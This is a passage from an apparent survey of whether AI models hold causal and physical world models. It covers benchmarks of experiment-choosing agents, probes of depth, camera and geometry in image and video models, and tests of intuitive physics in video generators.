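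In harder problems, the agent must work out what to ask. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates failing systems such as greenhouses and data centres, each with about 25 controls. The agent can run up to 15 experiments, then must recommend a repair and explain the cause. The names are realistic, but the program assigns causal roles at random, so domain knowledge can mislead. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at both tasks in 43% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. On a companion test that states which comparison to make, Opus 5.5 scored up to 98%.

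Across the 12 models, agents gave a correct causal account for only 55% of their working repairs. GPT-6 Astra's recommended repairs worked in 53% of cases, and a script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them did nearly as well. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also scores the answer and the recovered causal mechanism separately, and reports that agents often stop experimenting too early.

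### Choosing research experiments

Real research problems have meaningful names and a literature, which should suit language models better. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting data for pretraining. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate fixed model wrote and ran the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked with the same coding model and the same 40 hours on one graphics processor. The best human attempt on each problem set the baseline for

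$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{computing time the model needed to reach it}}.$$

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half the experts' computing time. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Hiding the scoring rule roughly halved the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, though that test covered only four problems.

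Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. This directly tests whether models can predict the effects of interventions, and they partly succeed, but it doesn't show where the predictions come from. The models were trained on a great deal of text about machine learning, and none of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. A researcher can also improve a score by trying sensible changes and keeping the ones that work, without knowing why they work.

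### Recalled text, a procedure or a causal model

The altitude question needs only recalled text. The ice cream question needs a procedure, and so does the search for direct causes, where a short script succeeds. None of these answers requires a causal model inside the network, although a network might use one. The following tests should give different results depending on how a model reaches its answers:

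| Test | Recalled text | Procedure with written notes | Causal model in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the names with nonsense words | Fails | Works | Works |
| State the reverse of a familiar causal relation | Gives the familiar answer | Follows the statement | Follows the statement |
| After the experiments, remove the notes and ask about a new intervention | Fails | Fails | Works |
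| Edit the activations that represent one causal link | No orderly change | Changes the current step at most | Changes every answer that depends on the link |

*Causal Discovery Bench* uses meaningless names, so recalled facts can't explain its results. They can't explain the success of Lampinen and colleagues' agent either, because the causal link it was tested on was held out of training. Neither result shows whether the agents followed a procedure or used an internal model, because they could look back at their experiments while choosing what to do.

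Richens and colleagues' theorems do not settle this either. An agent that chooses well under enough interventions must encode a causal model somewhere, but an agent with tools can keep that model in its notes or in a program. In the repair test, agents normally had access to only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history instead, its success rate rose from 41% to 56%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's did not change. This suggests that at least some of the information Astra used about the system was in the text it could reread. To find out how much was also in its activations, researchers would have to remove that text or edit the activations directly.

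## Depth and geometry inside image and video models

An agent that runs experiments can keep its findings in written notes, but an image model has only its activations. Image models are also a good place to look for causal variables, because computer graphics already supplies a causal model of how a picture arises. In the cow photographs, pose and light were part of the noise. A rendering program computes their effects explicitly:

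$$X := G(S, C, M, L)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $S$ the shape and position of every surface, $C$ the camera's position and direction, $M$ the materials and $L$ the lighting. $S$, $C$, $M$ and $L$ count as causal factors because someone can change each one without changing the others. Moving a lamp changes the shading in a room but not the furniture. Researchers usually probe for depth, which is the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel, and for the surface normal, which is the direction the surface faces there. Both describe $S$ relative to the camera, so depth changes when either the object or the camera moves.

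One pixel rarely determines these factors. The brightness of a matte surface is roughly

$$\text{share of light reflected} \times \text{strength of the light} \times \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the surface normal and the direction of the light. Let the light have strength 1. A white wall that reflects 80% of the light at an angle of 60° has a brightness of 0.4, and so does a grey wall that reflects 40% and faces the lamp directly. If someone moves the lamp so that it faces the white wall and strikes the grey one at 60°, the white wall rises to 0.8 and the grey one falls to 0.2. A model that stores only brightness cannot predict this.

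A probe can be fairly accurate without any such separation. In photographs of rooms, the floor is usually at the bottom, close to the camera and facing up, so a probe could partly predict both depth and normals from a pixel's height. Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the model can change one factor and hold the others fixed, as a renderer can. To test that, researchers have to edit the activations.

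### Depth and surface direction in still pictures

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, compared models with different training tasks. They froze each model and trained a small non-linear network to predict depth or normals at every pixel from activations at several layers. The table shows the share of pixels with a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true one, or a predicted normal within 11.25° of the true one:

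| Model | Training task | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Normals, rooms | Normals, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 93.4% | 68.8% | 62.0% | 47.6% |
| DeiT III | Classifying images | 86.9% | 59.7% | 39.6% | 26.9% |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from text | 82.6% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 40.3% |
| MiDaS | Predicting depth | 78.7% | 58.5% | 49.6% | 39.9% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 67.9% | 36.3% | 44.6% | 30.3% |
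| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 52.1% | 25.0% | 28.9% | 17.0% |

DINOv2 beat MiDaS, a network trained specifically to predict depth. DINOv2's developers had used several test datasets, including the room images, to select its training images, so its score on rooms may partly reflect training on similar scenes. It also led on the objects, where this explanation is weaker.

CLIP seemed to capture little more than rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". Its predictions of surface direction looked blurry but plausible for rooms, and were clearly wrong for objects, which appear in many poses. The caption-matching task may not be the only cause. El Banani and colleagues also tested a CLIP model that used a convolutional network instead of a transformer. Both models were trained on LAION images, but the convolutional one reached 78.1% depth accuracy on rooms, compared with 52.5% for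 the transformer. They could not identify a single factor that explained CLIP's low scores.

A flexible probe could calculate surface normals from a representation of depth alone, because the direction a surface faces follows from how depth changes between neighbouring pixels. Success on both tasks therefore does not show that a model stores depth and normals as separate variables.

### Changing the depth inside an image generator

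In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) edited the depth signal in a version of Stable Diffusion trained without depth data. The model generates a picture by removing noise in steps. Since a generated scene has no true depth, they estimated it by running MiDaS on the finished picture. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted those estimates with an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the best probe on a copy with random weights.

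The depth signal appeared early. After five of the 15 steps, the probe's error had fallen to 0.53, although the picture still looked very noisy to a person. In one example, a hotel room, the probe recovered the layout at step 5, but MiDaS could not recover it from the unfinished picture until step 11.

Chen and colleagues shifted a picture's depth map by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. During the first three denoising steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted map, leaving the prompt and starting noise unchanged. Across 1,855 edits, the new picture's depth differed from the target by a median of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original. The generator therefore uses the depth signal to lay out the scene.

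This is weaker evidence that depth is separate from the other factors. Chen and colleagues compared the edit with no edit, but not with a random change of the same size. They also did not measure whether light and materials stayed the same, and they left lighting and texture to future work.

A few manual edits are more suggestive. When Chen and colleagues copied an object in the depth map and moved the copy further away, a second object appeared in the picture at about the right distance. In one case the second object was also smaller, but they had already shrunk it in the target map to match the perspective. In others it was blurred, as distant objects are when a camera focuses on something near, although the map had not specified any blur.

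### Camera direction and lighting

Camera direction is harder to isolate, because moving a camera also moves objects around the picture. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) avoided this with computer-generated scenes of a red sphere and a blue sphere on a checked floor. As the camera moved around the spheres, its aim and zoom changed to keep their centres at the same two pixels. Only perspective, shading, shadows and the look of the floor could reveal the camera direction.

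Ding fitted a linear readout to each of eight frozen models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and several diffusion models. For comparison, he trained a small network on measurements of the spheres and their shadows. At camera positions like those used to fit the readouts, the models' average errors were between 2° and 7°, and the small network's was 2.4°. Accuracy at these positions therefore can't show whether a model represents direction or only a few measurements of the picture. At positions well outside the fitted range, the small network's error rose to 63°, where guessing gives 90°. Seven of the eight models stayed between 6° and 8.5°, and the eighth, Stable Diffusion 3, reached 22°. However, the models may have seen similar views in pretraining.

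In the image generator PixArt-α, the viewing direction occupied a two-dimensional plane of the activations, and this plane hardly moved when Ding varied the position of the light across these scenes. The planes before and after this change had an overlap of 0.90, where 1 means identical. The readout from PixArt-α also kept working outside the fitted range. Camera direction is therefore largely separate from lighting in these scenes, but not from shape. When cylinders replaced the spheres, the readouts failed outside the fitted range, and with scanned household objects, no single plane worked for every pair.

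Ding then removed the plane, which raised the error of the view direction decoded at the network's next block from 7° to 37°. Removing a larger set of other directions raised it only to 9°, so later blocks depend on the plane for information about the view. But when Ding fixed the plane at a new view direction while PixArt-α regenerated a picture, the view turned by at most 7° instead of the requested 90° or 180°, and the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture changed.

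Ding changed only the activations at the two spheres, which may explain the failure, because the evidence for the view is spread over the floor, the shadows and the background. Chen and colleagues had adjusted activations across the whole picture. PixArt-α may therefore have another representation that does control the view.

### Materials and hidden surfaces

Materials have received less attention than depth. Ding cites earlier evidence that generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, encode "intrinsic images", which separate a surface's own colour from the light falling on it. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023) used yes-or-no classification tasks to study Stable Diffusion's knowledge of 3D scenes. El Banani and colleagues object that recognising what is in the picture can help a model answer such questions. A model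 that recognises a window, for example, could guess that it is made of glass without analysing how it reflects light. They therefore prefer predictions at every pixel.

But those predictions also leave out whatever is hidden from view. A depth map has one distance per pixel, so if a tree hides the back half of a cow, the map contains only the tree's distance there. A model could get every depth right without representing a whole cow. To test whether a generator represents the hidden half, a researcher could edit its activations to remove the tree and see whether a complete cow appears.

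### Reconstructing a scene from video

Video has an advantage over separate pictures because it can approximate an intervention on the camera. When someone films while walking around a still room, $C$ changes while $S$, $M$ and $L$ stay the same. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much 3D structure models learn from video. They tested four video generators and V-JEPA, a video model trained without labels, and compared them with DINOv2, applied to each frame separately, and Fast3R, a network trained on 3D data to reconstruct scenes.

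Huang and colleagues froze each model, ran video clips through it and saved the activations for four frames. For the generators, they added some noise to the clip and saved the activations of a middle layer during a single denoising step. They then trained a readout on these activations, using four transformer blocks that exchange information within and between frames. Three output heads predict the 3D position of every visible point relative to the first camera, the depth at every pixel, and the position and direction of each camera.

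They used two video collections: CO3Dv2, which shows single objects from all sides, and DL3DV, which shows large, cluttered scenes. In the table, lower is better for point and depth error, and the point errors are multiplied by ten. The camera score is the share of frame pairs whose rotation and direction of movement are both correct to within a given angle, averaged over angles up to 30°.

| Model | CO3Dv2 point error | Depth error | Camera score | DL3DV point error | Depth error | Camera score |
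|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frame by frame | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Aether | 0.501 | 0.249 | 0.571 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
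| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

Fast3R leads on CO3Dv2, which was part of its training data, but the video generator WAN2.1-14B beats it on all three measures on DL3DV, a dataset Fast3R was not trained on. Training on general video can thus make 3D structure easier to recover from a model than training on 3D data does, at least in scenes unlike the 3D training set. Aether, a version of CogVideoX fine-tuned with 3D objectives, similarly did better than CogVideoX on large scenes, which resemble its fine-tuning data, but had slightly higher point and depth errors on single objects.

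DINOv2 predicts depth on DL3DV better than V-JEPA or CogVideoX, but its point error is by far the highest. Depth can be estimated from a single frame, whereas predicting points requires placing several frames in one scene. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the readout alone has to work out how the frames fit together.

### How far to trust the readout

The readout is a small transformer with far more flexibility than a linear probe, so it could learn some geometry during its own training. Huang and colleagues repeated the DL3DV test with a readout half as wide. The four models they compared kept the same ranking, but WAN2.1-14B's point error rose by 25% and Fast3R's by 12%, which narrowed the gap between them. They used DINOv2 as their lower baseline and did not report results for an untrained video network, so it is hard to know how much geometry the readout could recover without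 pretraining.

The reference geometry is also an estimate, because another network, VGGT, produced the "true" points, depths and camera positions from all the frames of each video. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (Paul, Kaushik and Yuille, 2026) shows that VGGT, Fast3R and similar networks can hallucinate geometry. They built dense 3D shapes from pictures of unrelated scenes, repeated copies of one picture and pure noise. In one test, about 89% of the picture pairs came from different scenes and should have had no overlap, but the network DUSt3R found no overlap in only 26% of pairs.

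Huang and colleagues ran VGGT on real videos of single scenes, where this failure is less likely, and trained the readout to put less weight on points where VGGT's confidence was low. The remaining errors probably don't explain WAN2.1-14B's lead. Fast3R is the same kind of network as VGGT, so it would be more likely than WAN2.1-14B to share VGGT's mistakes, and VGGT builds on DINO features, which should help DINOv2.

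Explicit geometry has a clear advantage in spotting impossible scenes. COLMAP, an older program, matches points between pictures and keeps only those that fit the rules of projection. On noise or mixed scenes, it finds little or no valid geometry. Paul and colleagues asked 11 people to compare videos from eight methods that generate new views of a scene. With nine input pictures per DL3DV scene, a score based on COLMAP had a rank correlation of 0.98 with people's judgments of 3D consistency, compared with 0.24 for MEt3R, a score based on a learned network.

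### Model size and training task

Increasing model size gives mixed results. In Huang and colleagues' test on part of CO3Dv2, WAN2.1 with 14 billion parameters had a 23% lower point error than the version with 1.3 billion, but CogVideoX with 5 billion parameters did 2% worse than the version with 2 billion. The larger WAN model also trained on extra high-quality video, so its size may not be the reason it did better.

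Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?*, found the same split between WAN and CogVideoX on DL3DV, again with VGGT as the reference. They also compared eight video generators with ten vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. The generators had a better average camera score, 0.527 against 0.330. The vision-language models were better at identifying which objects appeared in a video, with an average precision of 92% against 70%.

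The training task therefore affects which factors are easy to read from a model's activations. A video generator has to keep a room consistent as the camera moves, while captions more often name objects than give their distances. Shen and colleagues combined the two kinds of information by joining the activations of WAN2.1-14B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and one readout design matched or slightly beat the better model on each task.

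### Matching points across views

Another test of 3D knowledge measures whether a model gives the same physical point similar activations from different angles. El Banani and colleagues matched each point in one picture to the point in a second picture that had the most similar activations. At a middle layer of DINOv2, 47% of the matches in indoor scenes were correct when the views were less than 15° apart, but only 8% were correct when the views were more than 60° apart. The last layer did slightly better on these widely separated views, with 11% correct.

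Stable Diffusion was among the best models on objects seen from similar angles and among the worst when the angle changed a lot. On chairs, it often confused one leg with another, as if it had encoded "chair leg on the right of the picture" rather than a particular leg. El Banani and colleagues suspect this is related to a known fault in 3D models built from image generators, where an animal can end up with several faces.

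Models rank differently on this test than on direct reconstruction. Huang and colleagues found that DINOv2 was better than V-JEPA at matching points on CO3Dv2 but worse at reconstruction. Among video generators, however, better matching went with better reconstruction. The noise added to the generators' input may partly explain why they do worse on matching than their reconstructions suggest.

Matching and reconstruction also test different abilities. If a model's activations for a chair leg were identical from every side, it would match the leg perfectly across views, but those activations would contain no information about the camera's position. Reconstruction requires information about both the leg and the camera. Poor matching is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks 3D knowledge, and good matching is weak evidence that it has separated the scene from the camera.

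Extra training can make features more consistent across views. In *Multi-View Foundation Models*, Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025) added layers to DINOv2 that compare several views, and trained them on known matches from 230 scenes. Matching improved, but ImageNet classification accuracy fell from 62.5% to 58.0%.

### Learning geometry from fewer examples

Schölkopf and colleagues hoped that a model with the right causal factors would need fewer examples to learn a new task. Video pretraining brings a similar saving without a causal objective. Huang and colleagues trained two versions of VGGT on the same limited 3D data, one with its usual DINO features and one with frozen features from WAN2.1-14B. On DL3DV, the point error was 2.751 with DINO features and 1.034 with WAN features. The WAN version usually beat the standard one with less than a tenth of the 3D data. Huang's team did not have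 the resources to test whether this advantage lasts at the much larger scale of VGGT's original training.

Explicit training on geometry can also reduce the need for general pretraining. Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Geometric Foundation Models for Multi-view Diffusion*, built a generator of new views that works on the features of a network trained to reconstruct 3D scenes. It learned 4.4 times faster than one that worked on ordinary compressed images. It was competitive with methods built on large text-to-image models, although its diffusion model had no text-to-image pretraining.

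## Physical dynamics inside video models

A model can recover the geometry of a still room without being able to predict what happens when something in the room moves. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, describe a video of moving objects with two equations:

$$z_{t+1} \approx z_t + \delta\,F(z_t) \qquad I_t = R(z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the physical state at frame $t$, such as each object's position and velocity. $F$ is the law of motion, $\delta$ is the time between frames, and $R$ renders the frame $I_t$. A video model receives only the frames. It could recover the state without learning the law, or learn a rule that agrees with the law only for states like those in its training data.

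### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists use violation-of-expectation tests to study what infants know about objects. An infant watches two nearly identical scenes, one of which is physically impossible, and researchers treat a longer look as a sign of surprise. In a version for video models, a ball rolls behind a screen and reappears in one clip but not in the other. A model that has learned that objects persist should predict the second clip less accurately.

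Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, ran such tests on V-JEPA. This model learns to fill in hidden regions of ordinary videos, but it predicts an encoder's representation of the region instead of its pixels. For the test, they gave it the past frames and measured its error on the next ones:

$$\text{surprise} = \left\| \, p(f(\text{past frames})) - f'(\text{next frames}) \, \right\|_1$$

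Here $f$ is the encoder, $p$ is the predictor and $f'$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The clip with the higher surprise in each pair is classified as the impossible one, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. V-JEPA's accuracy was 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, without any training on these tasks.

A smaller V-JEPA, trained only on tutorial videos, shows which principles the method covers:

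| Principle (benchmark) | V-JEPA | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Objects persist (IntPhys) | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects keep their shape (IntPhys) | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Unsupported objects fall (GRASP) | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity (GRASP) | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia (GRASP) | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Solidity, collision (GRASP) | No significant gain | |
| Gravity, solidity (InfLevel) | No significant gain | |

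The model did well on what happens to a single object and badly on how objects affect each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the low frame rate, the rarity of collisions in the training videos, and the possibility that learning how objects interact requires handling them.

The kind of training video mattered more than the amount. A model trained on 128 hours of tutorial clips, repeated many times, still scored over 70% on every IntPhys principle, but one trained only on short clips of hand movements scored near chance.

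VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and the language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only slightly better than untrained networks. The language models' scores are only roughly comparable, because these models had to name the impossible clip in words. VideoMAEv2's low score may also come from the way the test measures surprise. Pixel error includes errors on details such as leaves and shadows, which could outweigh the error from a missing ball even if the network's activations encode that the ball is missing.

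### Accurate inside the training range

Predicting exactly where a ball will go is harder than telling a possible clip from an impossible one. Kang and colleagues tested this harder task with simulated videos of coloured shapes, for which they knew the physical laws and could generate unlimited data. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball moving sideways as it fell. They trained video generators from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips, then had them continue new clips from the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds.

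On constant motion, the largest of the main models, trained on the most data, had an average speed error of 0.012 for balls with speeds and sizes within the training range. This is almost perfect, since the measuring method itself gives an error of 0.010 on the true videos. For balls with speeds or sizes outside that range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help. As the training set grew a hundredfold, a medium-sized model's error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

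The training loss cannot prevent a video model from learning a rule that fails outside the training range. Suppose all the training balls move at speeds between 1 and 4. One rule keeps each ball's speed constant, and another moves it to the nearest speed between 1 and 4. Both rules predict every training video perfectly, so adding more videos from the same range would not distinguish them. But under the second rule, a ball that starts at 0.5 speeds up to 1.

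Kang and colleagues found that the generators tended to imitate the closest training case. When they added mirror images of the fast-ball clips, so that the training set showed fast motion in both directions, a slow ball in a generated video could reverse direction after the first few frames.

Kang and colleagues also tested which features determine how close a new clip is to a training example. In one test, every training ball was red and every square was blue. When the generator continued a clip of a red square, the square could turn into a ball. By comparing features two at a time, they found that the generators prioritised colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. Colour outranked velocity even though velocity determines where an object goes next and colour has no effect on motion in these videos. No object in the training set changed shape, so a model that had learned that shapes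 persist would have kept the square, even with no evidence about red squares.

The generators did better at combining familiar objects in new ways. In a second simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks. There are 70 ways to choose the four, and Kang and colleagues kept ten of them for testing. As the training set grew from 6 combinations to 60, the share of test videos that people judged physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. The number of training videos also grew tenfold, so the improvement may come from the greater variety, the larger number of videos, or both.

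These experiments used small generators trained on narrow data. Like the orbit study, they are therefore weaker evidence about generators trained on web video, which includes objects of every colour moving at many speeds. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that those larger-data generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce its laws. They are also harder to test, because they usually follow a text prompt. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video because the prompt describes it falling.

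### Running a generator backwards

A generator might represent physics internally even when its videos violate physical laws. To test this with a probe, researchers need the generator's activations for existing clips that they know to be plausible or implausible. But a generator starts from random noise, so it has no natural set of activations for an existing clip.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, solved this by running the generator in reverse. These generators work on a compressed version of the video, called a latent, which a separate network produces. At each step the generator computes a velocity $v$ that moves the latent $Z$ a little way from noise towards a clean video. Esmati and colleagues started with the latent of a real clip and subtracted these movements one at a time:

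$$Z_{t_k} = Z_{t_{k+1}} - \Delta t \; v(Z_{t_{k+1}}, t_{k+1}).$$

After 100 steps they had approximately the noise from which the generator would have produced that clip, along with the generator's activations at every step. For each layer, they averaged the activations from halfway through these steps over the whole clip, and trained a linear probe on the averages to classify the clip as possible or impossible.

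Probes on the generator WAN-1.3B classified an average of 81.27% of single clips correctly across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.36% for probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, a newer version of V-JEPA. Probes on the clean latents, before the generator processed them, performed at chance. The generators CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B also beat V-JEPA 2 on average, although they were not trained to produce useful representations.

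The size of WAN's lead depends partly on the scoring, because these figures are averages over layers. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, 2026) found that probes could not detect plausibility in the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers, but their accuracy on IntPhys then jumped to about 85–95%. A model with a third of its layers at 50% and the rest at 90% would average 77%. WAN's best layer reached 88.9%, so the two models may be about equally good at their best layers.

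The result also depends on following the generator's path closely. With 20 reverse steps instead of 100, the recovered noise reproduced the original video with only a mild loss of quality, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%.

Esmati and colleagues also probed the generators on Kang and colleagues' videos of falling balls. Linear readouts explained at least 99% of the variation in starting position and 88–99% in starting speed. These generators therefore encode much of the state $z$. This is weak evidence that they also encode the law $F$, because a readout can calculate speed from neighbouring positions, as with the planets' force.

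### Whether the generator creates the signal

Esmati and colleagues conclude from the chance result on the latents that the generator constructs the physical signal itself. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, shows that this baseline was too weak. A linear probe on a latent averaged over time misses most impossible events, because they are changes over time. Suppose one part of the latent is 1 when a ball is in a certain region and 0 when it is not:

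| Event | Frames | Average | Total size of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball leaves once | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ball vanishes, returns and vanishes | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 3 |

The averages are identical, but the sizes of the changes differ. Ghorbani divided WAN's latents into a coarse grid, took the absolute change from frame to frame in each cell, and trained a linear readout on those values. The readout identified the impossible clip in 78% of IntPhys pairs.

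The latent therefore already contained the information, and the generator only made it easier to extract. Ghorbani's readout was right for 62% of single clips, well below the figures for WAN's layers.

The 78% score also weakens the case for IntPhys as a test of physics. A readout of local changes contains no law of motion, yet it gets most pairs right after training on a few hundred labelled clips. V-JEPA's 98% is harder to explain this way, because V-JEPA had no labelled clips to learn from, and Ghorbani found that choosing the clip with the largest change is right 50% of the time.

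### The most readable layers and the most sensitive ones

Esmati and colleagues also tested which layers affect the physics of the generated videos. They added random noise to one layer's activations throughout generation, then ran the result backwards and measured how much their probes' plausibility scores fell.

| Generator | Layer where plausibility is easiest to read | Layers where noise did most harm |
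|---|---|---|
| WAN-1.3B | 22 of 30 | The first nine, especially 3 to 5 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 21 of 30 | The first few |
| LTX-2B | 17 of 28 | Early and late layers |

Noise did the most harm in early layers, but a linear probe could read the physics most easily from later ones. Esmati and colleagues favour the explanation that early layers establish the physical structure and later layers put it in a form that the probe can read. Noise in the early layers may instead degrade the whole picture, including its physics, because every later layer depends on them. The probe's score does not distinguish damage to the physics alone from damage to the whole picture.

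Joseph and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on V-JEPA 2. About a third of the way through the model, some attention heads (the parts that combine information from different patches) draw mainly on nearby patches and frames. When the researchers suppressed this local processing, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, and a probe for the direction of motion explained 14% of the variation instead of 97%. Accuracy on the control task, classifying ImageNet pictures, hardly changed (33.7% to 33.1%), so the damage was specific to tasks that involve motion.

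### One physics engine or separate signals

Joseph and colleagues found no evidence that V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 store each object's velocity once and reuse it for every calculation, as a physics simulator does. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction only became readable about a third of the way through, at the same depth as plausibility. The activations that carry direction barely overlapped with those that carry plausibility. The average angle between them was 69°, where 90° means no overlap.

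They conclude that the models use separate representations for separate tasks instead of a shared physical state. The angle alone does not establish this, because a network could compute plausibility from direction and store the answer elsewhere. A second result supports their conclusion better. When they suppressed only the processing of nearby frames, accuracy at judging plausibility fell to chance (51.9%), while the direction probe still explained 83% of the variation. A readable direction is therefore not enough for a correct judgment of plausibility.

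The ball's direction of motion was also encoded across many dimensions. Editing the activations along one probe's direction left the decoded angle more than 80° from its target, while editing along all the probes' directions brought it within 0.5°. These edits changed what a probe decoded, but Joseph and colleagues did not test whether they also changed where the model predicted the ball would arrive.

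Pretraining therefore produced activations from which speed and direction can be read, but not the compact, separate variables that causal representation learning aims for.

### A harder benchmark and stronger probes

IntPhys 2 replaces the simple scenes of IntPhys with photorealistic ones that have moving cameras and more complicated occlusion. Esmati and colleagues' linear probes scored only 55–68% on single clips, for both generators and encoders. Either the models contain little information about these scenes, or a linear probe on averaged activations is too simple to find it.

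*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares probes of different strength on two benchmarks. Each scene in the first, IntPhys 2, has two possible and two impossible clips. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, which happens by chance in one scene in six (17%). The second, Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), pairs similar videos that have opposite answers, and a model must get both right. The attentive probe in the table is a small transformer that reads the activations for every patch and frame.

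| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

The choice of probe reverses the ranking. LTX-Video, the only generator of the three, ranks best with linear probes and worst with attentive ones. VideoMAE goes from last to first on IntPhys 2, which suggests that models trained to predict pixels do encode plausibility and that the surprise test failed to detect this. The IntPhys 2 scores are rough, though, because the test set has only 51 scenes, so each is worth about two percentage points.

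When Punzo and colleagues trained the attentive probe on shuffled labels, its scores collapsed, so it was not just memorising. But it could still have learned what violations look like in these particular datasets. More than half of the MVP pairs come from InfLevel, where V-JEPA's own surprise signal was correct only 62% of the time. The probe, by contrast, had about 3,000 labelled pairs to learn from.

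Shuffling the frames before the model processed them lowered the attentive probes' MVP scores by 14 to 49 points. On IntPhys 2, shuffling had no effect on the score of the attentive probe for V-JEPA 2.1, the newest version of V-JEPA. That probe needed several frames but not their order, so it can't have relied on the objects' paths.

### Why a model can register physics and still break it

Esmati and colleagues' probes evaluate finished clips, but a generator starts from noise and must produce one sequence of events. It can encode that a ball has vanished and still have no mechanism that prevents it from generating such a clip. As in the cow-and-grass example, its training loss may also depend more on getting the background right than on tracking a small ball.

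Ghorbani's main experiment illustrates the difference using models that generate human movement as joint positions, so the physics of every intermediate estimate can be calculated exactly. The most common fault was floating, in which a walking body hovers several centimetres above the floor. In one model, the estimate of the final motion already showed this fault after a fifth of the denoising steps, and 80% of the samples that floated then also floated at the end. The information about floating accurately described the motion the model was about to produce, but did not correct it.

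Adding a layer's activations to an equally well-tuned readout of this estimate barely improved predictions of balance or of whether the feet were off the ground, although Ghorbani had expected the layers to contain physical information that the estimate did not show. Adding a layer did help predict how fast a jumping body falls, raising the explained variation from 35% to 43% a fifth of the way through denoising, but the gain faded as denoising went on. Nobody has made the same comparison for a video generator.

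### Telling a law from a set of cases

A high plausibility score cannot show that a model has learned a physical law, because impossible events are also unfamiliar. A model that had only memorised typical motion would predict poorly when a ball vanishes, but it might predict just as poorly when a hidden magnet pulls a ball uphill. Comparing its predictions for impossible events with those for rare but possible ones would help distinguish memorisation from knowledge of the law.

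Extrapolation is a more direct test. For a ball thrown sideways, horizontal speed $v$ and downward speed $u$ follow separate rules:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t \qquad u_{t+1} = u_t + g\,\delta,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If someone throws the ball faster than any ball in the training data, it should land farther away but after the same time. A model that copies the nearest training case will make it land too close. Changing the ball's colour should alter neither the distance nor the time.

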